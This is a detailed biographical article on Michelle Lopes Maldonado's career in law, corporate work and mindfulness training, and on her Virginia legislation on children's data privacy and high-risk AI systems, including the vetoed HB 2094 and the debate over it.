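# Michelle Lopes Maldonado: career and work on AI policy

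## Law, AOL and leadership teaching before 2021

Michelle Lopes Maldonado (born 1969 in Falmouth, Massachusetts) is an American lawyer and former state legislator who works on AI policy. She sat in the Virginia House of Delegates as a Democrat from January 2022 to 31 May 2026, though many online biographies still list her as a delegate. She sponsored many of the state's AI bills. The best known is HB 2094, a 2025 bill on AI systems that decide matters such as hiring and lending. It passed both chambers, but the governor vetoed it. In June 2026 she became associate director of AI policy at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. Before politics she practised corporate law from 1996 to 2000, worked at the internet company AOL until 2007 and at an online university until 2018, and then ran her own firm, Lucenscia, which trained managers in mindfulness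 and emotional intelligence.

Virginia's legislature, the General Assembly, has a House of Delegates with 100 members on two-year terms and a Senate with 40 members on four-year terms. Its own guide describes it as a "citizen legislature", made up mostly of people with a full-time occupation elsewhere. Delegates earn a base salary of $17,640 a year plus a daily allowance, according to Ballotpedia's *Virginia General Assembly*. Pay has barely changed since 1988, Kutner (2026) reported in *Virginia legislators could get first pay raise in 40 years*. A June 2026 budget proposal would have raised it to as much as $55,000. One delegate, Irene Shin, had to go part-time at her nonprofit job after winning office, WHRO (2026) reported. Maldonado kept her firm while she served and described this as full-time work for part-time pay.

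Sessions open in January and are short. The rules allow 60 days in even years and 30 in odd years, with an extension of up to 30 more. In practice the odd-year session runs to about 45 days (46 according to Virginia Tech's *General Assembly* page). Both chambers must pass a bill in that time, unless a committee "continues" it, or holds it over, from the first session of a House term to the second. The governor may then sign the bill, veto it or send it back with amendments. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members present in each chamber, or 67 delegates and 27 senators with full attendance, so a party with a narrow majority can pass a bill but can't override a veto on its own.

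### Law firms, AOL and an online university

Maldonado graduated from Barnard College in New York in 1991 and from George Washington University Law School in 1996, according to the Virginia House of Delegates' *Michelle Lopes Maldonado*, a record that the House Clerk's office compiles. A full-time American law degree takes three years, so she would have started in 1993. Her usual biographies don't cover the two years between college and law school. At Barnard she studied Latin American studies and Spanish language and literature. In law school she concentrated on technology, international and business law, according to ITIF's *Michelle Lopes Maldonado*.

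Most of the biographies were written by her or her hosts, and they tend to give employers and titles without years. The fullest dated list is in *Michelle Maldonado*, a profile on the voter-information site Local Candidates, but the profile cites no source for it. The job dates below come from that list unless another source is named, and they are best read as approximate.

Maldonado's first employer was probably McKenna & Cuneo, a Washington firm that specialised in government contracts. The dated list gives McKenna Long & Aldridge for 1996 to 1998, as does the higher-education site EvoLLLution, which profiled her about a decade before ITIF did. That firm was formed in 2002, when McKenna & Cuneo merged with Long Aldridge & Norman, of Atlanta, so she must have worked at one of those two. ITIF says she practised technology, corporate and government contracts law at Reed Smith and Dentons,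 a name that dates from 2013, because McKenna Long & Aldridge merged into Dentons in 2015. In 1998 she moved to the business transactions group at Reed Smith, where she stayed until 2000.

She then joined AOL, at the time the largest internet provider in the United States, headquartered in northern Virginia. She was counsel, then senior legal counsel, then business development director, and left in 2007. It is unclear when she moved from the legal department to the business side. ITIF credits her with leading strategic partnerships there, but the published accounts of those seven years include no named deals or products, so it is hard to tell how closely she worked with the technology itself.

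In Sounds True's *Compassion as a Superpower*, an interview from June 2021, Maldonado recalled working for a technology company as the dot-com bubble burst. Everyone she knew envied her the job, but she was "unfulfilled for so long". She did not name the company, but the dates fit AOL. In Mindfulness Exercises' *Michelle Maldonado on Mindful Leadership in a Divided World*, a podcast she recorded as a delegate, she said that few legislators "grew up in the tech space" and could tell a company that its excuses were untrue and that it could stop what it was doing. She was claiming authority over the industry based on having worked inside it, and her legal and business posts at AOL are the main support for that claim.

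From 2008 to 2018 she worked for American Public University System (APUS), a for-profit online university with many students in the military. She began as director of corporate and strategic relationships and became associate vice president in 2011. She arranged education partnerships with companies and industry bodies, and ITIF says she built the organisation's first functions for managing those relationships and analysing partner data.

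She also started to write about leadership there. In November 2012 she launched the *Authentic Leadership Series*, interviews with professionals from different industries. After the first 14 months, Maldonado explained that she admired people who combined technical and nontechnical abilities, and that leaders often lacked the courage, compassion and self-awareness this takes. She also spoke on these themes at human-resources conferences. She told the podcast's host, Sean Fargo, that after one keynote an audience member who worked for the Search Inside Yourself Leadership Institute gave her the institute's book. The institute teaches a mindfulness course that began at Google. She joined its teacher training, at first only to improve her own conduct as a manager. Fargo, who trained alongside her, placed the training in about 2012 or 2013, while the dated list has 2015.

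### Lucenscia

The founding date of Lucenscia is also uncertain. The dated list gives 2015, but Maldonado told Sounds True that she formed the company in 2017 and had been doing the work for several years before she went full-time in 2018. The company sold leadership and team training, keynote talks, coaching and workshops on unconscious bias (prejudice that people do not know they hold).

Maldonado's client list is self-reported. She gave keynotes or programs for Microsoft, LinkedIn, Deutsche Telekom, Pfizer, Fitbit, Dell, TD Bank and the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, according to an essay for 1440 Multiversity, a retreat centre in California where she taught. The list may include organisations where she gave only one talk. In her answers to a 2024 campaign survey, published in Ballotpedia's *Michelle Maldonado*, she also listed United Nations peacekeepers, federal law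 enforcement at the southern border and congressional staff recovering from the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021. Neither account gives dates, fees or results.

Her teaching certificates are easier to pin down. Mindful Leader's *Michelle Maldonado*, a conference biography, lists these:

- Level 2 certified teacher with the Search Inside Yourself Leadership Institute
- certified mindfulness teacher, professional level, with the International Mindfulness Teachers Association
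- certified emotional intelligence practitioner with Genos International, a training company

The Search Inside Yourself Leadership Institute's *Michelle Maldonado* page lists her among its certified teachers, which gives the first certification outside support. All three certifying bodies are private, and no American state licenses mindfulness teachers.

She also taught on other people's programs. The most prominent was a coaching certificate from Daniel Goleman, the psychologist and journalist whose 1995 book popularized the term "emotional intelligence". She was on its founding faculty from 2018 and was also a "meta-coach". At 1440 she led the introspection part of True North Leadership, a course that Bill George, former chief executive of the medical device maker Medtronic, had developed at Harvard. Participants practised pausing before they reacted, taking the other side's perspective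 in a conflict and looking for similarities with people unlike themselves.

Her biographies mention awards as "Woman of the Year" and "Top Corporate Leader", which the House record dates to 2015 and 2016 without naming who gave them. Mindful (2020), a magazine, listed her among twelve women in the mindfulness movement nominated by their peers. Tami Simon, the founder of Sounds True, was also on the list and interviewed her the next year. By then Maldonado was also on the faculty of the Inner MBA, a nine-month course from Simon's company. The same people in this small field taught together, interviewed one another and wrote one another's introductions, so the praise in these sources is less reliable than the facts they report.

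*A Bridge to Better* is an open letter with a resource guide, though it is sometimes called a book. Maldonado and her family wrote it in 2020, after the killings of Breonna Taylor, Ahmaud Arbery and George Floyd, and put it online for free. The guide has sections for the self, the family, the community and the organisation, each with reflection questions and further reading. The line "Risk is not binary" appears near the end. Maldonado told Simon she meant that taking a stand sets off a chain of effects and cannot be classed as simply safe or dangerous. She said that school systems, company boards and government agencies were using the guide within days, but she did not name any.

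### What she taught

The notes to *Michelle Maldonado*, a Coaching for Leaders podcast episode with her, describe mindfulness as paying attention, with curiosity and kindness, to what is happening now in the body, the mind and the surroundings. Beginners start with their breathing. Mindfulness has a practical purpose at work, because a manager who notices what she is thinking can also notice how it affects the person in front of her.

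Maldonado described the method in most detail in the Sounds True interview. She told Simon that organisations behave badly because people bring their life stories, traumas and inherited beliefs to work and clash with colleagues who do the same. She therefore thought change starts with individuals. When Simon asked which kind of inner work does the most good in the world, Maldonado chose emotional intelligence, with mindfulness as its foundation, because people want a framework they can follow.

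Goleman's framework has four parts: self-awareness, self-management, social awareness and relationship management. Maldonado said she would spend the most time on self-awareness because the other three depend on it. She had people picture three concentric circles, with themselves in the middle, other people in the next ring and their surroundings in the outer one. People learn to pay attention to themselves and then have to extend that attention to others and their surroundings.

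Simon pressed her on what good self-awareness does in a toxic workplace. Maldonado called the work "simple, but not easy" and gave the example of someone in a bad meeting. He notices the story running through his head and the tightness in his chest or shoulders. That gives him the chance to take a "purposeful pause" and decide what to say and what to leave unsaid, and his calm may then spread to others.

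This is decent advice for the person in the meeting, but it does much less about a company whose incentives are the problem. Maldonado said investors and shareholders often have "an exaggerated sense of influence and control", but she recommended patience, reasoning that companies took decades to become what they are. Her evidence was mostly personal. She said her team in her last corporate job had brought in millions of dollars more than the other teams, and that her boss had asked her how. She gave no figures from Lucenscia's clients.

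She taught her bias training in a fixed order, designed so that people would not feel accused. She began with biology, explaining that human brains scan for threats and sort strangers from allies because survival once depended on it. She then turned to personal history and trauma. The brain, she said, predicts from "the narrow data set that's called your life", so someone whose few encounters with a group were frightening will expect more of the same. She introduced unconscious bias itself only after that, followed by microaggressions (small, often unintended slights), identity and finally how to design a workplace where people feel safe to speak.

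One of her examples was *The Jetsons*, a cartoon about a family of the future that children of every background in her neighbourhood loved. It had no people of colour in it. She thought those children learned from this absence, without being told, that the future had no place for them, and that the absence later shaped whom adults could imagine running a company.

Maldonado's remark about a narrow data set closely resembles the standard explanation of how AI systems come to discriminate, which is that they learn from skewed past examples. AI did not come up in the 2021 interview. But by the time she wrote bills about discrimination by automated systems, she had spent years explaining to managers how a decision can be unintentionally unfair.

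She gave a workplace example of this. A team she had worked with designed a new product for the public and was proud of it. Everyone in the finished imagery was a middle-aged or older white man, except for two women, who were crying. Maldonado noticed this immediately, but the team had not. She said that to raise such a problem, colleagues need compassion from one another and need to feel heard, valued and seen. They also need accountability, because there is "nothing worse" than a stated standard that nobody has to meet. She expected the team's leader to enforce such standards.

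## Election in 2021 and the move into technology policy, 2021 to 2024

Maldonado first ran for office in 2021, while still leading Lucenscia. She said the attack on the US Capitol and the killings that had prompted *A Bridge to Better* moved her to run.

Maldonado ran in the 50th district, which covered Manassas and part of Prince William County, in northern Virginia. Its Democratic delegate, Lee Carter, was also seeking the party's nomination for governor in 2021. Carter raised about $84,000 for the House primary and Maldonado about $56,000, but she won with 1,558 votes (44.1%) to Carter's 1,355 and activist Helen Zurita's 617, according to Ballotpedia. During the general election campaign, she turned down an endorsement from the abortion-rights group NARAL because the group supported defunding the police. In November she defeated the Republican, Steve Pleickhardt, with 54.7% of the vote.

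She won the redrawn 20th district in 2023 with just over 56% of the vote. In June 2024 she came seventh of twelve in the Democratic primary for Virginia's 10th congressional district, with 1,412 votes (3.2%). She won re-election to the House of Delegates in November 2025 with 73.9%, against a Republican who had unofficially withdrawn but was still on the ballot.

### Committee posts

A bill in the House goes to a committee first, and many bills get no further. The Speaker appoints the committee members. In January 2022, Cardinal News published the Speaker's list, which put Maldonado on the Communications, Technology and Innovation committee and two others. But the Clerk's record for that year, the Virginia House of Delegates' *2022 Session Information*, lists her only on the other two. It lists Jackie Hope Glass, who was not on the January list at all, on the technology committee, so Glass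 probably took Maldonado's seat.

| Session | Maldonado's committees | Chair of the technology committee |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Education; Privileges and Elections | Emily Brewer (Republican) |
| 2023 | Courts of Justice; Education; Privileges and Elections | Emily Brewer |
| 2024 | Probably the same as in 2025 | Cliff Hayes (Democrat) |
| 2025 | Communications, Technology and Innovation; Courts of Justice; Labor and Commerce; Privileges and Elections | Cliff Hayes |
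| 2026 | Communications, Technology and Innovation; Courts of Justice; Labor and Commerce; Finance | Cliff Hayes |

The 2023 and 2025 rows come from the Virginia House of Delegates' *2023 Session Information* and *2025 Session Information*. The 2024 entry is inferred from the 2025 row, because appointments to the technology committee last for a whole House term, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Interim Studies & Commission Listings*, and both years fell in the same term. The 2026 committees come from the Virginia Public Access Project, a nonprofit that tracks state politics. Democratic leaders picked Hayes as chair in December 2023, when they announced the committee chairs for their new majority (Virginia House Democrats, 2023).

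The technology committee considers how people and companies use technology, along with technical research, standards and the state government's technical needs. It had 22 members in 2025. Maldonado was a member but never chaired it.

She had more formal power on other committees. On Courts of Justice, which deals with civil and criminal law, she chaired the judicial subcommittee and carried the resolutions nominating state judges, whom Virginia's legislature elects. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, also lists her as vice-chair of the full committee in 2026. On Labor and Commerce, which covers employment and business regulation, she chaired the subcommittee on insurance and financial institutions. She also sat on Finance, which handles taxes, and Privileges and Elections, which handles voting law and constitutional amendments.

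### Bodies that study and coordinate

Much of Maldonado's standing on AI came from four bodies that cannot pass or block a bill. One is the Technology & Innovation Caucus, a bipartisan group of legislators from both chambers. *Delegate Michelle Maldonado*, a Virginia Department of Housing and Community Development biography from her time in office, describes her as the caucus's founder and chair, though in her 2024 campaign survey she had said she "co-founded" it. She also chaired the caucus's AI work group.

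The second is the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which studies technology questions for the General Assembly and can recommend bills. Maldonado sat on the commission and its AI and blockchain subcommittees, but she did not lead the commission. Senator Adam Ebbin chaired the AI subcommittee in 2024, and Hayes led the commission in 2026.

She also served on a task force on AI, cybersecurity and privacy at the National Conference of State Legislatures, which supports lawmakers and their staff across the country. The task force published a primer on state AI regulation in 2023. Several of its members also belonged to the fourth body, the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, which had the most direct effect of the four on what states proposed.

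James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, started the multistate AI working group. More than 60 lawmakers began meeting in September 2023, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. Axios (2023) reported a month later that about 90 legislators and staff were meeting every two weeks to write a bill template with shared definitions. By October 2024 the group had over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states. Maldonado was the only Virginian on its steering committee, which chose the topics and the agenda.

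Maroney's reasoning came from earlier fights over data privacy, when technology companies had complained about having to follow a different law in each state. If lawmakers agreed on concepts and definitions early, each could write a bill to suit their own state and the bills would still be compatible. The group held briefings with outside experts and closed sessions where lawmakers could speak frankly. Members then used the ideas in bills they filed in their own states.

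Maroney's own bill failed in 2024, but it became the model for a Colorado law passed that year, the first in the country on AI systems that make important decisions about people. MultiState's *Consumer Protection Bills Addressing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) describes the next step. The group's discussions built agreement around the core of the Connecticut and Colorado texts, and members planned to introduce similar bills in at least a dozen states in 2025. The bills had three main requirements in common:

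- companies must take reasonable care to protect people from biased AI decisions
- they must write impact assessments, which are documented checks of a system's purpose, data and risks
- they must tell people when AI plays a substantial part in a decision about them

Maldonado and four other Virginia legislators, including the Republican senator Todd Pillion, signed an open letter that IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published in late 2024. The letter promised draft model bills by early January, but added that a draft from some of the group's members did not mean the rest endorsed it.

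Fortune (2024) reported that industry tentatively supported these bills but resisted demands for more transparency and for a right to sue over AI discrimination. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, briefed the working group in January 2025 and urged it to include that right.

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that gets over 90% of its funding from the private sector, had arranged the group's meetings. It withdrew in February 2025 after its role also came under attack from critics of state AI laws. In a statement added to the forum's announcement of the group (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024), its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, wrote that lawmakers had set the agenda and denied trying to import European-style regulation.

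### The children's data law

In the 2024 session Maldonado was chief patron (Virginia's term for main sponsor) of two substantial technology bills. Only HB 707, on children's data, became law. Its official title is "Consumer Data Protection Act; protections for children", and it amended the state's general privacy law. Her IAPP biography lists it among her signature laws as "Virginia's first Online Child Data Privacy Act".

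The bill covers children under 13 whom a company knows to be children. The version first filed would have banned companies outright from selling such a child's data or using it for targeted advertising or for profiling that feeds into important decisions (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). The final law allows all three if a parent consents, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). Without consent, companies also may not keep using the data for longer than the service needs. The law limits the collection of a child's precise location, and a company must show the child a signal the whole time it is collecting it.

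LegiScan's *VA HB707* records that the House passed the bill 98–0 on 6 February 2024 and the Senate passed it 39–0 on 4 March. Just before the Senate passed the bill, Senator David Suetterlein, a Republican, proposed raising the age limit from 13 to 18 and lost 19–20. The age limit mattered a lot because a 1998 federal law already required parental consent for collecting data online from children under 13. Teenagers had much less protection, and HB 707 did not add to it.

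Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, sent the bill back with a rewritten text. The House rejected his version 44–56 on 17 April. The Senate rejected his changes to its matching bill, SB 361, 19–21 on the same day, according to FastDemocracy's *Consumer Data Protection Act; protections for children*. Youngkin signed both bills on 17 May, and they took effect on 1 January 2025.

Maldonado's claim to the law mostly holds up. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 707* (2024) lists her as patron, but she shares the credit with Senator Schuyler VanValkenburg, who sponsored SB 361 according to Husch Blackwell (2024), a law firm that tracks privacy bills. The state's privacy law already required companies to follow the federal rules when they handled a known child's sensitive data, so HB 707 was first only in adding detailed limits of Virginia's own.

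Maldonado told constituents in her newsletter, *Legislative Highlights*, that she had passed more bills in 2024 than any other House Democrat, and more bills unanimously than anyone else in the House.

### The first AI bill

Her other bill, HB 747, was far more ambitious, and she was its only sponsor. She filed it on 9 January 2024, the same day as HB 707. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 747* (2024) would have regulated "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those intended to make, or be a "controlling factor" in making, a decision with serious effects on someone's access to credit, criminal justice, education, employment, health care, housing or insurance. Colorado later used the lower bar of "substantial factor", so an employer whose software only advised a human recruiter would have had a better chance of escaping Maldonado's bill than Colorado's law.

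The bill split the duties between two parties. A developer, the company that builds or substantially changes a system, had to tell its customers about the system's intended uses, known limits and risks of algorithmic discrimination (unlawful discrimination that results from using the system). A deployer, the company that uses the system to make decisions about people, had to do more:

- take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable discrimination
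- run a risk management program at least as strict as a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency
- complete an impact assessment before first use, and another within 90 days of any significant update
- tell people that it was using AI to make a decision about them, and why

The rules for deployers were to start on 1 July 2026. Only the attorney general could enforce the bill. Penalties were up to $1,000 per violation, or $1,000 to $10,000 for a wilful one, plus legal costs. Those sums are small for a large company, although each violation would have counted separately.

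Another section covered generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. Any such system built or substantially modified from 1 October 2024 would have needed an impact assessment and "appropriate levels" of safety, predictability and cybersecurity before anyone could offer it in Virginia. The bill did not define those levels. It also required developers to help search engines and social media platforms perform their duties under the act, but no section gave those companies any duties. The requirement looks like a remnant of a longer draft.

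NAMIC, a trade association for mutual insurance companies, wrote to the House technology subcommittee on 31 January to oppose the bill. It wanted insurance taken out, arguing that insurers would otherwise face a second set of rules that conflicted with the state's insurance code. The committee's substitute text of 5 February kept insurance in but cut the bill back in other ways. It dropped the section on generative AI and presumed that a system complied if it met "artificial intelligence standards", a term it left undefined.

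The substitute changed the bill to exclude anyone acting in a "commercial or employment context" from the definition of "consumer", yet the bill still protected a consumer's access to employment. A rejected job applicant might therefore have had no protection, even though hiring was one of the main problems Maldonado wanted to address.

The committee continued the bill to 2025 by voice vote the same day, so there is no record of how each member voted. LegiScan's *VA HB747* shows no further action on it.

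Pluribus News' *Q&A* with Maldonado, from early 2025, describes her as one of the first lawmakers to file this kind of bill and says such legislation became a model for other states. She was certainly early, since Colorado's governor did not receive that state's bill until May 2024. But MultiState traces the 2025 wave of bills to the Connecticut and Colorado texts, so Maroney has a better claim to having provided the model. Maldonado filed HB 747 about four months after Maroney's group began meeting. The group's discussions may well have shaped her bill, although it is hard to tell who contributed what.

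JCOTS took up HB 747 after the session, and on 3 September 2024 its AI subcommittee heard a comparison of the bill with SB 487, Senator Lashrecse Aird's bill on the government's own use of AI. Maldonado stressed that her bill would apply to every industry, not just the public sector, and said she wanted to adjust its definitions, according to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *Meeting Summary* (2024). The members also discussed the penalties. Ebbin told staff to work with Maldonado and Aird on language that would merge the two bills.

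By January 2025, Maldonado and Aird were both sponsoring legislation on high-risk AI with the commission's backing (Virginia Mercury, *These bills would regulate high-risk artificial intelligence use in Virginia*, 2025). Maldonado's new bill was HB 2094.

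## The 2025 session and the veto of HB 2094

Maldonado filed HB 2094 on 7 January 2025. It was her second attempt to regulate high-risk AI, after HB 747. Committees in both chambers rewrote the bill. The version that reached the governor, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), would have taken effect on 1 July 2026.

### What counted as high-risk

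The bill applied to AI systems "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision on their own, or to be a "substantial factor" in making one. It did not specify whose intention counted. Consequential decisions covered mostly the same areas as in HB 747, such as hiring, lending and housing, but also included legal services and marital status. In criminal justice, the bill covered only release from prison or court supervision. Its coverage of parole would have had little effect, because government bodies grant parole and the bill did not apply to them.

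Colorado's law also used the term "substantial factor", but HB 2094 defined it much more narrowly. The AI output had to be capable of changing the outcome and be the "principal basis" for the decision. An output was the principal basis if it was used without human review, oversight, involvement or intervention, or without "meaningful consideration by a human". An employer could therefore have avoided the bill's requirements by having a recruiter properly weigh each recommendation. Having a recruiter approve the software's choices without reading them probably wouldn't have been enough, but people outside the company couldn't easily have told which was happening.

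The bill also excluded systems with any of four modest purposes, such as performing a "narrow procedural task" or preparing for an assessment that a decision would later rely on. The EU's AI Act has the same four exclusions, while Colorado's law has only two of them, according to *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The bill then listed 19 excluded technologies. Most were uncontroversial, such as calculators, spreadsheets and spam filters, but the list also included chatbots that give information or recommendations, as long as a use policy prohibited them from generating discriminatory or unlawful content.

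### How it would have worked for a job applicant

Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores job applications. A Virginia employer buys it and sets it to reject everyone below a certain score, without anyone reading those applications.

The software company would have been the developer. The bill would have required it to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination when customers used the tool as intended. Before selling the tool, the company would have had to give the employer documents on the tool's purpose, its known limits and risks, how the company had evaluated it and worked to reduce bias, and how to monitor the results. If the company later changed the tool in a way that created a new risk of discrimination, it would have had 90 days to update those documents.

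The employer, as the deployer, also had to take reasonable care, have a risk management program, and complete an impact assessment before first using the tool and again before relying on a significant update. The assessment covered the tool's data, outputs, reliability and monitoring, and whether the tool posed a foreseeable risk of discrimination. The bill did not explicitly require the employer to compare rejection rates for men and women or for different racial groups, although an employer probably could not judge the risk properly without doing so.

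If the attorney general sued either company, meeting the bill's requirements would have created a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care, which the attorney general could have tried to rebut with evidence. Following a recognised risk management standard would have created a similar presumption that a system met the related requirements.

The applicant would have received a notice by the time the tool was used on him. It would have had to explain in plain language what the tool measured, how it did so, why that was relevant to the job and what part humans played. If he was rejected and the decision drew on personal data that he had not supplied himself, such as data from a broker, he could have obtained the main reasons, corrected wrong data and appealed. He would have had none of these rights if the tool had scored only his application form. The employer could still have skipped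 human review of the appeal if such review was not "technically reasonable and practicable", or refused the appeal altogether if an appeal was not in his "best interest".

The bill may not even have protected him, because it repeated HB 747's contradictory definition of "consumer", which excluded anyone acting in an employment context. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, pointed out the conflict and described the bill as covering "potentially job hiring as well". A court might well have sided with applicants, since the employment category would otherwise mean very little and the bill directed courts to interpret consumer rights broadly. Still, it was strange to leave the conflict unresolved when the bill's sponsor kept using hiring as her example.

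The applicant also could not have sued under the bill, which contained no private right of action, but could still have sued under existing discrimination law. As with HB 747, only the attorney general could enforce the bill, and the penalties were up to $10,000 per violation. The attorney general first had to consider whether the company could fix the problem, and could give it 45 days to do so. A company that found its own violation had a defence if it fixed the violation within 45 days, showed that it had mitigated any harm and otherwise complied.

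The bill would have exempted many companies. It largely excluded banks, mortgage lenders and insurers if regulators already supervised them under suitable rules. It also largely excluded telehealth companies, and medical providers using AI recommendations that took effect only if a clinician acted on them. These exemptions removed much of the finance, insurance and health care that the bill otherwise covered. Companies could also have carried out "internal operations" in line with what a consumer would reasonably expect, wording that CSIS considered open to very broad interpretation. A company would have had to prove that it qualified for any exemption it claimed.

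### Maldonado's case and her critics

Maldonado made her fullest case for the bill in the January interview with Pluribus News, while the bill was still changing. She said technology companies already do quality assurance before they release a product, and that her bill would add a check for discrimination. If a hiring tool's output contained no women, for example, that would not prove the tool was wrong, but somebody would have to find out why. She did not see how this could stifle innovation, since the bill did not forbid anyone to use AI.

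This is a good argument for regulating software companies, which employ people to test software, but a weaker one for regulating employers that buy a finished product. Maldonado had told the interviewer that "we are focusing first on developers", but CSIS found that the final bill put the heavier burden on deployers, such as employers, because they had to write the impact assessments and deal with the people affected. CSIS imagined a public school trying to apply a highly technical fifty-page standard. The bill excluded government bodies, so the school would probably have been exempt, but a small private company could have had the same trouble.

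Industry critics focused on that problem. Crenshaw (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, warned that compliance costs would disadvantage small businesses and asked for a thorough review of how the bill fitted with existing Virginia law. The final text did not exempt small companies, but it required the attorney general to consider a company's size when deciding whether to give it time to fix a violation.

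Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified against the bill to a House subcommittee on 27 January. In *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094* (Thierer, 2025), he argued that only the largest technology companies could afford the paperwork, and that companies would have to wait for officials to interpret vague terms in a "highly politicized permitting process". The final bill had no such process. Companies would have kept their own assessments, which the attorney general could have demanded during an investigation.

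Thierer's better argument was that state and federal civil rights laws already prohibit algorithmic discrimination, so Virginia should enforce those laws and amend them where they fall short. The bill's wording partly supports him, because it defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* treatment or impact and so did not make any new kind of discrimination illegal. The bill would mainly have required records and notices. These could have made the existing laws easier to use, because job applicants rejected by software may never learn that it was involved.

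Maldonado did not make this point when Pluribus News asked why existing law was insufficient. She objected to thinking in "binary terms", much as she had in *A Bridge to Better*, and said she wanted both approaches. Thierer called the harm speculative, but Maldonado said hiring tools had already removed women and people of colour from the lists that human resources staff saw, and that similar problems had occurred in housing lotteries. She did not name any companies or cases.

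She wanted to act early because she thought lawmakers had waited too long on social media and were now trying to correct the damage. Thierer drew the opposite lesson from the same period, crediting light regulation with making American internet companies dominant and Virginia a centre of the data industry. He blamed European rules for Europe's lack of comparable firms and said HB 2094 was "essentially modelled after" European AI policy. CSIS found that the bill borrowed definitions and exclusions but concluded that the differences were much more important. The European law sets technical requirements for each high-risk product, while Virginia's bill only placed duties on organisations, mostly to disclose information.

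The interviewer also asked Maldonado why she did not prefer product liability, which would make companies pay for the harm their products cause. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, supported that approach. She answered that AI was "too new" for it and that checking systems before release was the right thing to do. This was the weakest part of her case, because if a technology is too new for courts to assign blame after something goes wrong, it is also hard to write detailed rules for it in advance. The governor later made a similar argument.

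Consumer groups thought the bill gave companies too much. In EPIC's *H.B. 2094, Virginia High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), a letter to state senators dated 16 February, the privacy group and the Consumer Federation of America opposed it unless lawmakers made eight changes. They wanted:

- an outright ban on AI tools that discriminate
- no presumption of reasonable care for companies that followed the bill's procedures
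- tighter definitions of "high-risk" and "substantial factor"
- coverage of workers, by removing the employment exclusion
- no "best interest" exception to the right of appeal
- narrower exemptions for whole organisations
- less freedom to withhold information as a trade secret, including from the attorney general
- a right for people to sue

The Senate passed its committee's version three days later without making these changes. Maldonado had expected the complaint about lawsuits. She told Pluribus News that nobody was completely happy with the bill, and that people would always call it too friendly to industry if it lacked a private right of action.

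### The $30 million estimate

Two National Law Review articles published on 28 March, four days after the veto, gave a figure of "nearly $30 million" in compliance costs. *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025) attributed it to unnamed "industry analysts". *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) stated it as fact in the middle of a summary of the governor's veto message, so a reader could easily think it was his number, although the message contains no cost estimate.

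The best-known industry estimate was almost ten times larger. In a February analysis reported by CIO Dive, Chamber of Progress, a coalition funded by technology companies, put the cost to Virginia's AI businesses at $290 million. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, repeated the number in *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025), a Cardinal News opinion piece urging a veto. The $30 million estimate has no named source, so it is weak evidence. It may be a decimal error, since $29 million would be "nearly $30 million", but there is no direct evidence for this.

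The larger number should also be treated with caution. Kovacevich valued Virginia's whole AI sector at $1.71 billion, so the bill would have cost about 17% of that, although some of the cost would have fallen on employers and other companies outside the sector. The Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025) predicted that small businesses could pay $10,000 to $500,000 a year. All these estimates came from groups campaigning against the bill. As Thierer noted in January, no state agency had studied what the bill would cost businesses. The state had estimated only its own enforcement costs, at $425,475 a year for two lawyers and an investigator.

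### Passage and veto

The bill passed narrowly at almost every stage, according to VPAP's *HB2094* (2025), the Virginia Public Access Project's record of its progress:

| Date in 2025 | Stage | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | House technology committee | 12–10 |
| 31 January | House Appropriations committee | 12–10 |
| 4 February | House of Delegates | 51–47 |
| 12 February | Senate General Laws and Technology committee | 9–3, with 3 abstentions |
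| 14 February | Senate Finance and Appropriations committee | 9–4 |
| 19 February | Senate | 21–19 |
| 20 February | House agreement to the Senate version | 52–46 |

At the Senate committee meeting on 12 February, Maldonado said every group that had approached the senators had got some, but not all, of what it wanted in the bill. The amendments won over some businesses. Andrews reports in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* that Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told the committee they supported the new version. The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI disclosure rules, also supported the bill, though it thought deployers might have too many of the duties.

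Governor Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March, the last day he could act on it. He could have proposed amendments instead, and Maldonado had said she was open to more changes. In the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto* (2025), he gave these reasons:

- Existing laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel already protected consumers.
- A "rigid framework" did not suit an industry that was changing so fast.
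- The burden would be worst for small firms and startups without large legal departments.
- The bill would cost Virginia jobs, investment and access to new technology.

He also pointed to his 2024 executive order on AI, which had set standards for state agencies and created a task force of experts. That order was a poor substitute for HB 2094 because it covered the government's own use of AI and, indirectly, the companies that sold AI to agencies, while Maldonado's bill excluded government and regulated private companies. She also objected because she wanted rules "that don't expire depending on who's in office", a remark from an earlier interview quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025).

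The House sustained the veto on 2 April. Only 52 delegates had voted for the final version, well short of the two-thirds needed to override. The bill was one of 157 from that session that Youngkin vetoed, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025).

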